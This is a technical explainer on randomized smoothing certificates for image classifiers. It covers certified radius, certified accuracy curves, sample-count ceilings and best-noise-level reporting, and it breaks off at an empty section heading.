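# How randomized smoothing results are reported: certified accuracy, average certified radius, and how both can mislead

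## What a randomized smoothing certificate measures

Randomized smoothing turns any existing image classifier into one whose predictions provably stay the same under small changes to the input. It makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. If that label comes up often enough, a theorem guarantees that no change to the image below a certain size, called the certified radius, can alter the result. Papers that compare smoothed classifiers compute this radius for each test image and summarize the radii in a few figures. The main ones are the average certified radius and certified accuracy, which is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly with at least a given radius.

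### Adversarial changes and their size

Randomized smoothing responds to a weakness of neural networks. An attacker can usually change a correctly classified image so slightly that a person would not notice, yet the network puts the altered image in a different class. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation. Many have trained networks to withstand known attacks, but resisting one attack is little evidence that a network will resist another. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, cite several such defences that stronger attacks later broke. A certificate proves, for a single image, that no change up to a stated size will alter the prediction, whatever attack produces it.

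Size here means straight-line (L2) distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every colour value of every pixel. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a change of size 1.0 could shift a single value across its whole range, or 255 steps on the usual 0–255 scale. A change of the same size, spread evenly, could instead shift ten values by about 80 steps each, a hundred values by about 25 each, or a thousand values by about 8 each.

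The numerical value of a certified radius depends on the units of the pixel values. Networks commonly take standardized images, made by subtracting the dataset's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. For CIFAR-10, a common test set of small photographs, the standard deviation is about 0.2, so a distance of 1.0 in the original units is about 5 in the standardized ones. Cohen and colleagues add the noise before standardizing, so their main results are in original units. They warn that the radii from some of their side comparisons, where they had to follow other groups' preprocessing, are not directly comparable with the rest.

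### From a noisy vote to a radius

Randomized smoothing builds a smoothed classifier from an ordinary network, called the base classifier, and the certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. For an input x, the smoothed classifier returns the label the base classifier is most likely to give to x plus Gaussian noise. The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each colour value, and it is the same for every input. This noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so noise at σ = 0.5 typically moves it a distance of about 28, while the certified radii at that noise level stay below 2.

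Take an image of a cat that the smoothed classifier labels correctly, and let p_A be the probability that the base classifier gives the label "cat" to a noisy copy. This is the image's accuracy under noise. If p_A exceeds one half, the certified radius is

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, that has a fraction p of the area under the standard bell curve to its left. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1, and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. The value grows without limit as p approaches 1.

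The formula follows from a worst-case argument. Suppose an attacker shifts the image by some change δ. The noisy copies now scatter around a new centre, and the base classifier may label fewer of them "cat". How many fewer depends on where in the space of all images the network switches from one label to another, which nobody can map for a large network. Only p_A is available, so Cohen and colleagues consider every possible base classifier with that p_A at the original image and look for the one that would lose the most "cat" labels after the shift. They show, by an argument close to the Neyman–Pearson lemma (a classic result on telling two distributions apart), that this classifier splits the space with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with "cat" on the original image's side and some other label beyond.

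For a share p_A of the noise to land on the "cat" side, the boundary must be at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the image. If the attacker moves the image a distance d straight towards the boundary, the share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function. The share stays above one half until the image reaches the boundary, at d = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Because the worst possible classifier still favours "cat" up to that distance, the real one does too.

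The radius cannot be increased without further knowledge of the network, because for any larger change to the input, some base classifier with the same p_A has a smoothed version that changes its prediction. But real networks don't have flat decision boundaries, and the true distance to a change of label may be much greater. Cohen and colleagues construct a case in which the smoothed prediction never changes anywhere, yet the formula certifies an arbitrarily small radius. A missing certificate therefore does not show that an input is vulnerable. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) describe certificates as sound but not complete in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*. For a given σ, the radius depends only on p_A, so two images with equal p_A get equal radii, however differently the network behaves around them.

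The formula is a simplification. The full theorem also uses p_B, the probability of the runner-up label, and gives a radius of (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). Since p_B can be at most 1 − p_A, substituting that limit yields the shorter formula, which never overstates the radius but can understate it considerably. With p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.10, the full formula certifies a radius of 0.58σ and the short one certifies nothing. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* that the short formula certifies nothing whenever p_A is one half or less. They expect the loss to matter most at high noise levels, where the votes spread over many labels. The short formula remains the usual choice because it needs a bound on only one probability. Cohen and colleagues also observed that the votes that don't go to the top label mostly go to a single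 other label, in which case the two formulas nearly agree.

### The CERTIFY procedure

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling, in a procedure they name CERTIFY:

1. Draw 100 noisy copies of the image, run the base classifier on them and take the most frequent label as a guess.
2. Draw 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get the guessed label.
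3. Turn the count into a lower bound on that label's probability. The bound may exceed the true value with probability at most α, which they set at 0.001.
4. If the lower bound is above one half, return the label together with σΦ⁻¹(lower bound) as the radius. Otherwise abstain.

The second batch has to use new copies because a label chosen for being frequent in one batch will tend to look more frequent there than it really is, so a bound computed from the same copies would no longer be valid. A wrong guess in the first step does little harm, since a label with less than half the votes will almost always fail the test in the fourth step, and the procedure then abstains.

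The third step uses the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on a proportion, which is the value of p at which a count at least as high as the observed one has probability α. Suppose that σ = 0.5 and that 99,000 of the 100,000 copies of the cat image are labeled "cat". The raw share is 0.99 and the lower bound is 0.98899. Φ⁻¹ of the bound is 2.29, and multiplying by σ gives a certified radius of about 1.145. If p_A were known to equal 0.99, the radius would be 1.163, so estimating p_A from samples reduces the radius only slightly here. With 990 of only 1,000 copies labeled "cat", the raw share would be the same but the certified radius would be only about 0.99.

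The number of copies in the second batch is the sample count N, also called the certification budget. The failure probability α applies to each image separately, so on a test set of 10,000 images, α = 0.001 allows up to ten false certificates on average.

The certificate applies to the ideal smoothed classifier, but a working system has to predict by sampling, and it abstains when the vote is too close. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker who stays just inside the certified radius may be able to push the vote near one half and force frequent abstentions, even though the ideal prediction has not changed.

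### The ceiling radius

Sampling also puts a hard limit on what CERTIFY can return. The best possible outcome is that all N copies get the same label. A label with true probability p would achieve this with probability p^N, so the lower bound is the p for which p^N = α, that is, α^(1/N). The largest radius that any input can receive is therefore

σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).

For N = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the lower bound is 0.99993 and the largest radius that can be certified is about 3.81σ. This limit applies even to a classifier that returns the same label for every image and is therefore robust at any distance. Cohen and colleagues say that a radius of 4σ needs roughly 100,000 copies, but that figure is rounded, and their formula requires about 218,000.

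| Sample count N (α = 0.001) | Ceiling in units of σ | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 2.46 | 0.62 | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 3.20 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 3.81 | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35 | 1.09 | 2.17 | 4.35 |

Each tenfold increase in N raises the largest certifiable radius by less than the one before. The three noise levels in the table are the ones most papers use. The row for N = 100,000 shows why, in nearly every results table, certified accuracy at σ = 0.25 is exactly zero at radius 1.0 and beyond, regardless of how good the model is.

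N = 100,000 is a convention, but some papers use fewer copies. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, give 10,000 to 100,000 as the typical range. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) uses 10,000 in a CIFAR-10 test. Zargarbashi and colleagues use 2,000, with 50 for the guess and 1,950 for the bound. With α = 0.001, the largest radius that 1,950 copies can certify is about 2.69σ. At σ = 0.5 that is 1.35, compared with 1.91 for 100,000 copies. A radius is hard to interpret without its N and α, and a different N can even change which of two models ranks higher.

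### Which label p_A refers to

CERTIFY does not use the correct label. If the base classifier labels 95% of the noisy copies of a cat image "dog", the image gets a valid certificate for "dog" with a radius near 1.64σ. Cohen and colleagues accordingly define p_A as the probability of the most likely label, whether or not it is correct.

Figures that involve accuracy need the probability of the correct label instead, and papers switch between the two. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) defines p_A by the most likely label in its background section. However, its abstract describes p_A as the base model's accuracy on noisy data, and the paper later treats the share of inputs whose p_A is at least 0.5 as the accuracy on unaltered images. Both uses make sense only if p_A is the probability of the correct label, which is what it means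 from here on. Under this definition, p_A is at most 0.05 for the cat mistaken for a dog. The two definitions coincide for inputs that CERTIFY labels correctly.

Sun and colleagues call an input easy if its p_A is above one half and hard if it is below. CERTIFY cannot certify the correct label for a hard input, except through its small failure probability. The smoothed classifier still gets some hard inputs right. For example, if "cat" is correct and gets 40% of the votes while two rivals get 30% each, "cat" wins but CERTIFY abstains. Whether an image is easy or hard depends on the classifier and the noise level, so the same image can be easy at σ = 0.25 and hard at σ = 1.0. In the CIFAR-10 results of Cohen and colleagues, the share of test images with a correct label and a positive radius falls from 77% at σ = 0.25 to 47% at σ = 1.0.

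### Training and test images

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but it rarely gives useful radii for an ordinary network, which is trained on clean images that look nothing like the noisy copies at moderate σ. The standard remedy, and the usual baseline in comparisons, is Gaussian training, which adds fresh Gaussian noise to the training images and trains the network to still give the correct label by minimizing the usual classification loss averaged over the noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues train at the same σ they use for certification. When they tried other noise levels in training, certified accuracy fell, and too little noise seemed to hurt more than too much. Lin and colleagues find a sharp drop for networks trained without noise.

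Most results use two photograph datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, with 10,000 images in its test set. ImageNet has much larger images in 1,000 classes. Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. Radii on the two datasets are not directly comparable, because larger images remain recognizable under heavier noise. Cohen and colleagues prove that doubling an image's width and height makes it possible to build a smoothed classifier with the same predictions and twice the certified radius.

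Computing time limits how many images a paper certifies. CERTIFY took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. Cohen and colleagues ran it on the whole CIFAR-10 test set, which takes about 42 hours per classifier at that speed. For ImageNet, they used 500 images, taking every hundredth image of the validation set. The full 50,000 would have taken about 64 days.

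## Drawing and reading a certified accuracy curve

For each test image, CERTIFY returns either a label with a certified radius or an abstention. A certified accuracy curve plots certified accuracy against a radius r. Certified accuracy at r is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Most papers print a few points of the curve as one row of a table.

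### Building a curve from ten images

Here are invented results for ten images at σ = 0.5, with 100,000 noisy copies per image and α = 0.001.

| Image | Correct label | Returned label | Lower bound on the top label's probability | Certified radius | Radius that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ship | ship | 0.99993 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| 2 | truck | truck | 0.99993 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| 3 | horse | horse | 0.9953 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
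| 4 | frog | frog | 0.964 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | car | car | 0.885 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 6 | deer | deer | 0.758 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 7 | plane | plane | 0.655 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 8 | bird | bird | 0.579 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 9 | cat | dog | 0.9993 | 1.60 | none |
| 10 | dog | (abstains) | 0.44 | none | none |

Image 9 has a valid certificate, but for the wrong label. Certified accuracy counts only correct labels, so image 9 is a failure at every radius, including zero. Image 10 is also a failure at every radius because CERTIFY abstains on it.

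Eight of the ten images have a radius that counts, so the curve starts at 80%. Moving right, it stays level until it passes one of the radii in the last column, and then it drops by a tenth. Reading its height at regular intervals gives the figures that papers usually print, shown here with the lower bound that an image needs to count at each radius:

| Radius r | Certified accuracy | Lower bound needed |
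|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 84% |
| 0.75 | 40% | 93.3% |
| 1.0 | 30% | 97.7% |
| 1.25 | 30% | 99.4% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 99.87% |
| 1.75 | 20% | 99.977% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 99.997% |

Someone who didn't check the labels would count image 9 and report 30% instead of 20% at radius 1.5. With 10,000 images, each step is 0.01 percentage points high, so the curve looks smooth. The curve never rises, so its height between two listed radii lies between the two printed values.

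The last column comes from solving the radius formula for p_A. As *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes, certified accuracy at r is the share of images that are correctly labelled and have p_A above Φ(r/σ). This required vote share rises quickly at small radii and slowly at large ones. At σ = 0.5, going from radius 0 to 0.25 requires another 19 votes in every hundred, while going from 1.5 to 1.75 requires about one more in every thousand. The requirement also depends on σ, so radius 1.0 requires 97.7% of the votes at σ = 0.5 but only 84% at σ = 1.0.

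Papers differ slightly in what they plot on the vertical axis. Cohen and colleagues plot "approximate" certified accuracy, so called because each certificate has a small chance of being false. They derive a correction for this but leave it out as negligible. At 99.9% confidence, it would lower a score by about one percentage point on 500 images and by about 0.2 points on 10,000. They also define the score with "at least r" in one place and "greater than r" in another. The two definitions differ only for images whose radius is exactly r, and the only radius that many images share is the ceiling.

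The formula for the radius matters more. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) follows the same routine of computing one radius per image and then reading off the score at any r, but it uses another formula:

R = √(−2σ² ln(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²)).

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, this formula gives a radius of 0.90, while Cohen et al.'s formula gives 1.16. Both certificates are valid, but the same votes produce a lower curve under the first formula, so two curves are comparable only if both use the same formula.

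### Reading the tables of 2019

Cohen and colleagues published the first widely copied tables of this kind. This is their table for CIFAR-10, in percent:

| σ | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 14 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 17 | 14 |

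*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) surpassed these scores the same year, raising the best result at radius 0.25 from 61% to 73%, and to 81% with additional training data. The pattern in the table still holds. In the first column, accuracy falls as the noise increases. At larger radii, accuracy drops to zero for one noise level after another, starting with the lowest, so the best σ depends on the radius.

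Subtracting neighbouring columns gives the share of images whose radii fall between them. On ImageNet at σ = 0.50, Cohen and colleagues report 57, 46, 37 and 29% at radii 0, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and zero at 2.0. This means 11% of the images have a radius between 0 and 0.5, 9% between 0.5 and 1.0, and 8% between 1.0 and 1.5. The remaining 29%, about half of the correctly classified images, have radii between 1.5 and 2.0. These radii must be below 1.91, the ceiling for this σ and N.

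### The plunge at the ceiling

The zero at 2.0 comes from the ceiling radius, not from a sudden failure of the classifier. Cohen and colleagues explain that every curve has to end at the ceiling, however robust the classifier is. In the example with ten images, radius 2.0 requires a lower bound of 99.997%, but 100,000 unanimous votes give only 99.993%.

The height of the vertical part of the drop equals the share of images with a unanimous vote for the correct label. Tables rarely show this height because they rarely have a column just before the ceiling. At σ = 0.50, it could be anything up to 29% for ImageNet and up to 8% for CIFAR-10.

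The appendix to Salman and colleagues' paper includes three CIFAR-10 networks whose training seems to have failed. One, at σ = 0.25, has a certified accuracy of 10% at every radius up to 0.75 and zero from 1.0. Another, at σ = 0.50, has 9% at every radius up to 1.75 and zero at 2.0. The third, at σ = 1.00, has 10% at every radius in the table. A network that gives nearly every image the same label would produce rows like these, since each class makes up a tenth of the test set. The flat lines end at different radii only because σ differs.

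With fewer copies, the curve plunges at a smaller radius. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to language models that detect attacks in network traffic, using only 200 copies per input. At σ = 0.25, certified accuracy on one dataset is still at least 60% at radius 0.30, then drops sharply near 0.46. On another dataset, the median certified radii at σ = 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00 are 0.456, 0.913 and 1.826. These match the ceiling radii for 200 copies and α = 0.001 to three decimal places. At least half the inputs have therefore reached the ceiling, and the median doubles only because σ does. More copies per input would be needed to find out how robust these predictions are.

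The ceiling is also useful for checking tables. The summary table at the start of Cohen and colleagues' paper lists 19% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 2.0 for σ = 0.50. That is impossible with 100,000 copies, because the radius is above the ceiling. Their detailed table lists zero for σ = 0.50 at that radius and 19% for σ = 1.00, so the noise level in the summary table is evidently wrong.

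### The column at radius zero

The first column gives the accuracy of the smoothed classifier, as Cohen and colleagues note, not that of the original, undefended network. The 57% on ImageNet already reflects the accuracy lost by classifying images under heavy noise, and an ordinary network that sees only clean images would score higher.

Cohen and colleagues trained an undefended network with the same architecture on clean images, attacked it, and plotted its accuracy under attack as a dashed line next to the certified curves. The dashed line is an upper bound on the undefended network's robust accuracy, since a stronger attack might cause more errors, while a certified curve is a lower bound on the smoothed classifier's. The smoothed classifier is certainly more robust wherever its curve lies above the dashed line. Where its curve lies below, we can't tell from the plot which is more robust,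 except at radius zero, where there is no attack and both lines show accuracy on unaltered images.

The first column slightly understates even the smoothed classifier's accuracy. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, CERTIFY gives a certified accuracy of 67% at radius zero. Cohen and colleagues also have a procedure that uses less computation and predicts a label without a radius. With 10,000 noisy copies of each image, it labels 69% of the images correctly. The figure is higher because this procedure only requires the top label to be clearly ahead of the runner-up, whereas CERTIFY requires the top label to have more than half of all votes.

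### What a zero or a missing certificate means

A zero beyond the ceiling carries no information about attacks, and a dash or a blank would be a better entry in such columns.

Below the ceiling, a low score still doesn't mean that attacks succeed on the rest of the images. On ImageNet with σ = 0.50, certified accuracy at radius 1.0 is 37%. The classifier gets another 43% of the images wrong or abstains on them at radius zero, before any attack. It labels the remaining 20% correctly, but their certificates end before 1.0, so some of them may be vulnerable at that distance and others may not.

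An attack gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Salman and colleagues designed one that targets the smoothed classifier and ran it on the CIFAR-10 models of Cohen and colleagues. At each step, the attack estimates the smoothed classifier's response by averaging over noisy copies of the image. With a single copy, it did worse than a standard attack on the base classifier. With more copies, it broke more images and brought the accuracy under attack closer to the certified curve, until the improvement levelled off at about 128 copies. The true robust accuracy lies between the two curves, and the images in the gap have been neither certified nor broken.

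### Crossing curves

One classifier often scores higher at small radii and another at large radii, as many of Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.5 show. The table below compares Gaussian training with two other methods. Consistency penalizes a network for labelling noisy copies of the same image differently, and Sun and colleagues designed the other method to concentrate on easy inputs.

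| Radius r | Gaussian training (%) | Consistency (%) | Sun and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.7 | 64.1 | 59.3 |
| 0.25 | 57.6 | 57.6 | 54.8 |
| 0.5 | 45.7 | 50.3 | 49.6 |
| 0.75 | 34.0 | 42.9 | 44.4 |
| 1.0 | 23.7 | 35.9 | 38.9 |
| 1.25 | 15.9 | 29.1 | 34.1 |
| 1.5 | 9.4 | 22.6 | 29.0 |
| 1.75 | 4.8 | 16.0 | 23.0 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gaussian training has higher certified accuracy than the method of Sun and colleagues by 9.4 percentage points at radius zero and by 2.8 at 0.25. Its certified accuracy is lower by 3.9 points at 0.5 and by 15.2 at 1.0. With straight lines drawn between the printed values, the two curves cross at a radius of about 0.35, where an image needs roughly 76% of the votes to be certified.

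The table doesn't show which method is better overall, because neither has the higher certified accuracy at every radius. Gaussian training protects more images against an attacker who can change an image by up to 0.25, while the other method protects more against one who can reach 0.5. Sun and colleagues call one model better than another only if it has the higher share of images at every level of p_A from one half upwards, which at a fixed σ means having the higher curve everywhere. They point out that, under this rule, sometimes neither of two models is better.

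By the printed scores, the curves cross for 20 of the 21 pairs of training methods in the table at σ = 0.5. The exception is CAT-RS, which treats easy and hard inputs differently in training and beats the older SmoothMix at every radius. Some of the crossings depend on a few tenths of a point and may be sampling error, but the overall pattern is too strong for that, because the order of the seven methods at radius 1.75 is almost exactly the reverse of their order at radius zero.

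Curves for different kinds of certificate can also cross. Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with an earlier method by Wong and colleagues that provides guarantees without sampling. With the same small network architecture, smoothing had higher certified accuracy at all but the smallest radii.

Models can be ranked once someone chooses a radius, preferably for a reason unrelated to the results. Salman and colleagues, for example, consider an attacker who may change every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by up to two steps on the 0–255 scale. The largest such change has an L2 norm of (2/255)√3072, or about 0.435, so a certified radius of 0.435 covers every attack of this kind. They select the model with the highest certified accuracy at this radius and report 68.2%. Based on the table above, the method of Sun and colleagues would outperform Gaussian training by about two points against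 the same threat. Sun and colleagues also recommend choosing a radius of interest before looking for the best model at that radius.

### Which radii a paper prints

When curves cross, an accurate table can make either method appear to win, depending on which radii it includes. In the table above, the method of Sun and colleagues beats Gaussian training at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, but Gaussian training does better at 0 and 0.25.

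The first column matters because methods that raise certified accuracy at large radii often lower it at radius zero. Salman and colleagues report in their main tables that they beat Cohen and colleagues at every radius, but those tables start at 0.5 for ImageNet and 0.25 for CIFAR-10. The accuracies at radius zero are in an appendix. Their ImageNet classifier with 56% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, against 49% for Cohen and colleagues, has 65% at radius zero, against 67%. The one with 17% at radius 3.5, against 9%, has 35% at radius zero, against 44%. The main text does mention "small drops" at radius zero, but a nine-point drop is large enough that the figures should have been reported there too.

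Changing a single training setting can raise a method's certified accuracy at some radii and lower it at others. Salman and colleagues train on images altered by an attack, with a parameter ε that limits the size of the alteration. In one of their CIFAR-10 comparisons at σ = 0.50, the network trained with ε = 0.25 has a certified accuracy of 64% at radius zero and 10% at radius 1.75. With ε = 2.0, the figures are 47% and 23%, and the two curves cross between radii 0.5 and 0.75. An author can therefore tune ε to improve the result at a chosen radius.

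The radius at which two curves cross also depends on the baseline. Elsewhere in their paper, Sun and colleagues report a weaker Gaussian baseline for the same dataset and σ, with certified accuracies of 65.7%, 54.9% and 42.8% at radii 0, 0.25 and 0.5. Against this baseline, their method is only 0.1 percentage points behind at radius 0.25, so the crossing moves from about 0.35 to about 0.25.

Wide spacing between columns also hides much of the curve. ImageNet tables usually list radii in steps of 0.5. At σ = 0.25 the ceiling on the certified radius is 0.95, so such a table shows only two nonzero points on the curve, at 0 and 0.5. Two methods' curves could cross twice between those points, and the table would not show it.

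### Equal scores on different images

Gaussian training and Consistency both score 57.6% at radius 0.25, but not necessarily on the same 5,760 images. Out of 10,000 images, the two sets could share anywhere from 1,520 to all 5,760. The two networks' scores at other radii show that their certified radii are distributed differently. At radius zero, at least 460 images count only toward Gaussian training's score, and at radius 0.5, at least 460 count only toward Consistency's.

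A curve shows how many images reach each radius, but not which ones. In the example with ten images, a second classifier could swap the radii of the ship and the bird, giving the ship 0.10 and the bird 1.91, and its curve would be identical. A classifier can also have a higher curve at every radius despite losing certificates on some images, because it gained more on others. Readers need the results for each image to tell whether any got worse.

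## Choosing the noise level for each radius

Papers usually train and certify a method at several noise levels, most often σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, which gives one certified accuracy curve for each. No σ has the highest curve at every radius, so many papers report a best-σ curve, which shows the highest certified accuracy that any of the noise levels achieves at each radius. This curve shows what a training method can do at a radius chosen in advance, but it usually doesn't describe any single classifier.

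### Why the best σ grows with the radius

Raising σ lowers the share of votes that an image needs to reach a given radius. At radius 0.75, the required share is 99.87% at σ = 0.25, 93% at σ = 0.5 and 77% at σ = 1.0. But heavier noise makes the image harder to recognize, so fewer of the votes are correct.

Near radius zero, the threshold is about one half at every σ. More noise then reduces the share of correct votes without lowering the threshold, so the smallest σ gives the highest certified accuracy. At large radii, the threshold for a small σ approaches 100% until the radius passes the ceiling, whereas a larger σ still allows some wrong votes.

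The same trade-off applies to a single image. Suppose 99% of its noisy copies get the correct label at σ = 0.25, 93% at σ = 0.5 and 70% at σ = 1.0. Ignoring sampling error, its certified radii are 0.58, 0.74 and 0.52, so the middle noise level is best. Doubling σ increases the radius only if Φ⁻¹(p_A) falls by less than half. If p_A is 99% before the doubling, it must stay above about 88%, and if it is 80%, it must stay above about 66%.

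### How papers report the best σ

Cohen and colleagues open their paper with a table of this kind for ImageNet. Each row gives a radius, the best σ for it, the certified accuracy at that radius and the same classifier's accuracy at radius zero. At radius 3.0, for example, the best σ is 1.00, with 12% certified accuracy and 44% accuracy at radius zero. The last column shows how much ordinary accuracy is lost to reach each certified score.

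The row for radius 2.0 contains the misprint mentioned earlier, which lists the 19% certified accuracy of σ = 1.00 under σ = 0.50. The error also affects the last column, which gives the accuracy at radius zero as 57%, the figure for σ = 0.50, instead of 44%, the figure for σ = 1.00. A reader who trusts the table will think that a single classifier has 57% accuracy at radius zero, 37% certified accuracy at radius 1.0 and 19% at radius 2.0, but none of the three classifiers comes close to matching all three figures.

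Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, give the correct pair, 19% and 44%, when they cite this result. Their own method puts a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, in front of an ordinary classifier. For each method and radius they print the best result over σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, with that model's accuracy at radius zero in small type beside it. Their ImageNet row looks like this:

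| Radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy (%) | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Same model at radius zero (%) | 82.8 | 77.1 | 77.1 | 60.0 | 60.0 |

The second line shows that three different models produced the five scores. The model that scores 29.5% at radius 2.0 is different from the one that scores 71.1% at radius 0.5, and its accuracy at radius zero is 22.8 percentage points lower.

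These companion figures are easy to get wrong. In their CIFAR-10 table, Carlini and colleagues pair the 43% that Cohen and colleagues report at radius 0.5 with an accuracy of 75%. In the original table, the 43% is for the σ = 0.50 model, whose accuracy at radius zero is 66%. The σ = 0.25 model reaches 42% at radius 0.5 and 77% at radius zero. Choosing σ = 0.50 over σ = 0.25 therefore gains one point at radius 0.5 and loses eleven at radius zero, and the incorrect pairing hides that loss.

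The best-σ curve also depends on the number of noise levels tried, since adding another can raise the curve but never lower it. Carlini and colleagues use only the three usual levels to make the comparison fair, although a diffusion model would have let them use others without training a new denoiser.

*DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses the same experimental setting. Its method denoises each noisy copy several times with different random seeds and takes a majority vote over the resulting labels. The paper reports higher certified accuracy on ImageNet than existing methods at every σ and every radius, with an average improvement of 7%. This is a stronger claim than having a higher best-σ curve, because a method can have a higher best-σ curve and still have lower certified accuracy at some noise levels.

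### A worked example with CAT-RS

Sun and colleagues list the certified accuracy of CAT-RS on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels. Taking the highest accuracy at each radius gives the best-σ curve.

| Radius r | σ = 0.25 (%) | σ = 0.5 (%) | σ = 1.0 (%) | Best-σ curve (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.3 | 62.3 | 43.2 | 76.3 |
| 0.25 | 68.1 | 56.8 | 40.2 | 68.1 |
| 0.5 | 58.8 | 50.5 | 37.2 | 58.8 |
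| 0.75 | 48.2 | 44.6 | 34.3 | 48.2 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 38.5 | 31.0 | 38.5 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 32.7 | 28.1 | 32.7 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 27.1 | 24.9 | 27.1 |
| 1.75 | 0 | 20.6 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| 2.25 | 0 | 0 | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 14.2 | 14.2 |

The curve falls from 76.3% certified accuracy at radius zero to 22.0% at radius 1.75, but no single model achieves both figures. The σ = 0.25 model has 76.3% at radius zero and 0% at 1.75. The σ = 0.5 model has 62.3% and 20.6% at those radii, and the σ = 1.0 model has 43.2% and 22.0%.

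Sun and colleagues advise fixing a radius first, as researchers who certify networks without sampling already do. They therefore recommend the best-σ curve, as long as N and α are the same for all methods. If the threat is a change of up to 0.5, a developer trains CAT-RS at σ = 0.25 and gets 58.8% certified accuracy. The poor results at σ = 1.0 don't matter, because nobody would use that model for this threat.

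The curve also makes comparisons between methods fair, since each is evaluated at the noise level that suits it. At σ = 1.0, Gaussian training beats CAT-RS at radii 0 and 0.25. On the best-σ curves, it leads only at radius 0 (81.3% to 76.3%) and trails at 0.25 (66.7% to 68.1%). The two methods also switch noise levels at different radii. At radius 1.25, the best σ is 1.0 for Gaussian training and 0.5 for CAT-RS, so comparing them at either fixed σ would handicap one of them.

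The best-σ curve misleads when one deployed model has to handle input changes of unknown size, because that model has a single σ and so only the accuracies in that σ's column of the table. With σ = 0.5, its certified accuracy is 14.0 points below the curve at radius zero, 8.3 at radius 0.5 and 3.6 at radius 0.75, and it certifies nothing beyond radius 1.91. Readers can't work out these losses from a paper that prints only the best-σ curve.

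### Why each input can't simply have its own σ

A single system can't produce the whole curve by running all three smoothed classifiers on every image and keeping the answer with the largest certified radius, because the certificates would be invalid. Its reported curve would usually be even higher than the best-σ curve, since each image would get the σ that suits it.

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies when the same smoothed classifier, with the same σ, classifies both the original image and the altered one. If the system picks another σ for the altered image, it uses a different smoothed classifier, and the certificate does not cover that classifier's prediction.

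Suppose the σ = 0.5 classifier labels an image "cat" with a radius of 1.2, and the σ = 1.0 classifier labels it "dog" with a radius of 0.9. The system uses the label with the larger radius, so it returns "cat" and reports 1.2. An attacker moves the image by 0.2, closer to the edge of the first classifier's "cat" region and deeper into the second's "dog" region. The radii may now be 1.0 and 1.1, in which case the system returns "dog". Both classifiers' certificates were correct, and the σ = 0.5 classifier still returns "cat", but the combined system has changed its label at a sixth of the distance it reported as safe.

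### Early repairs

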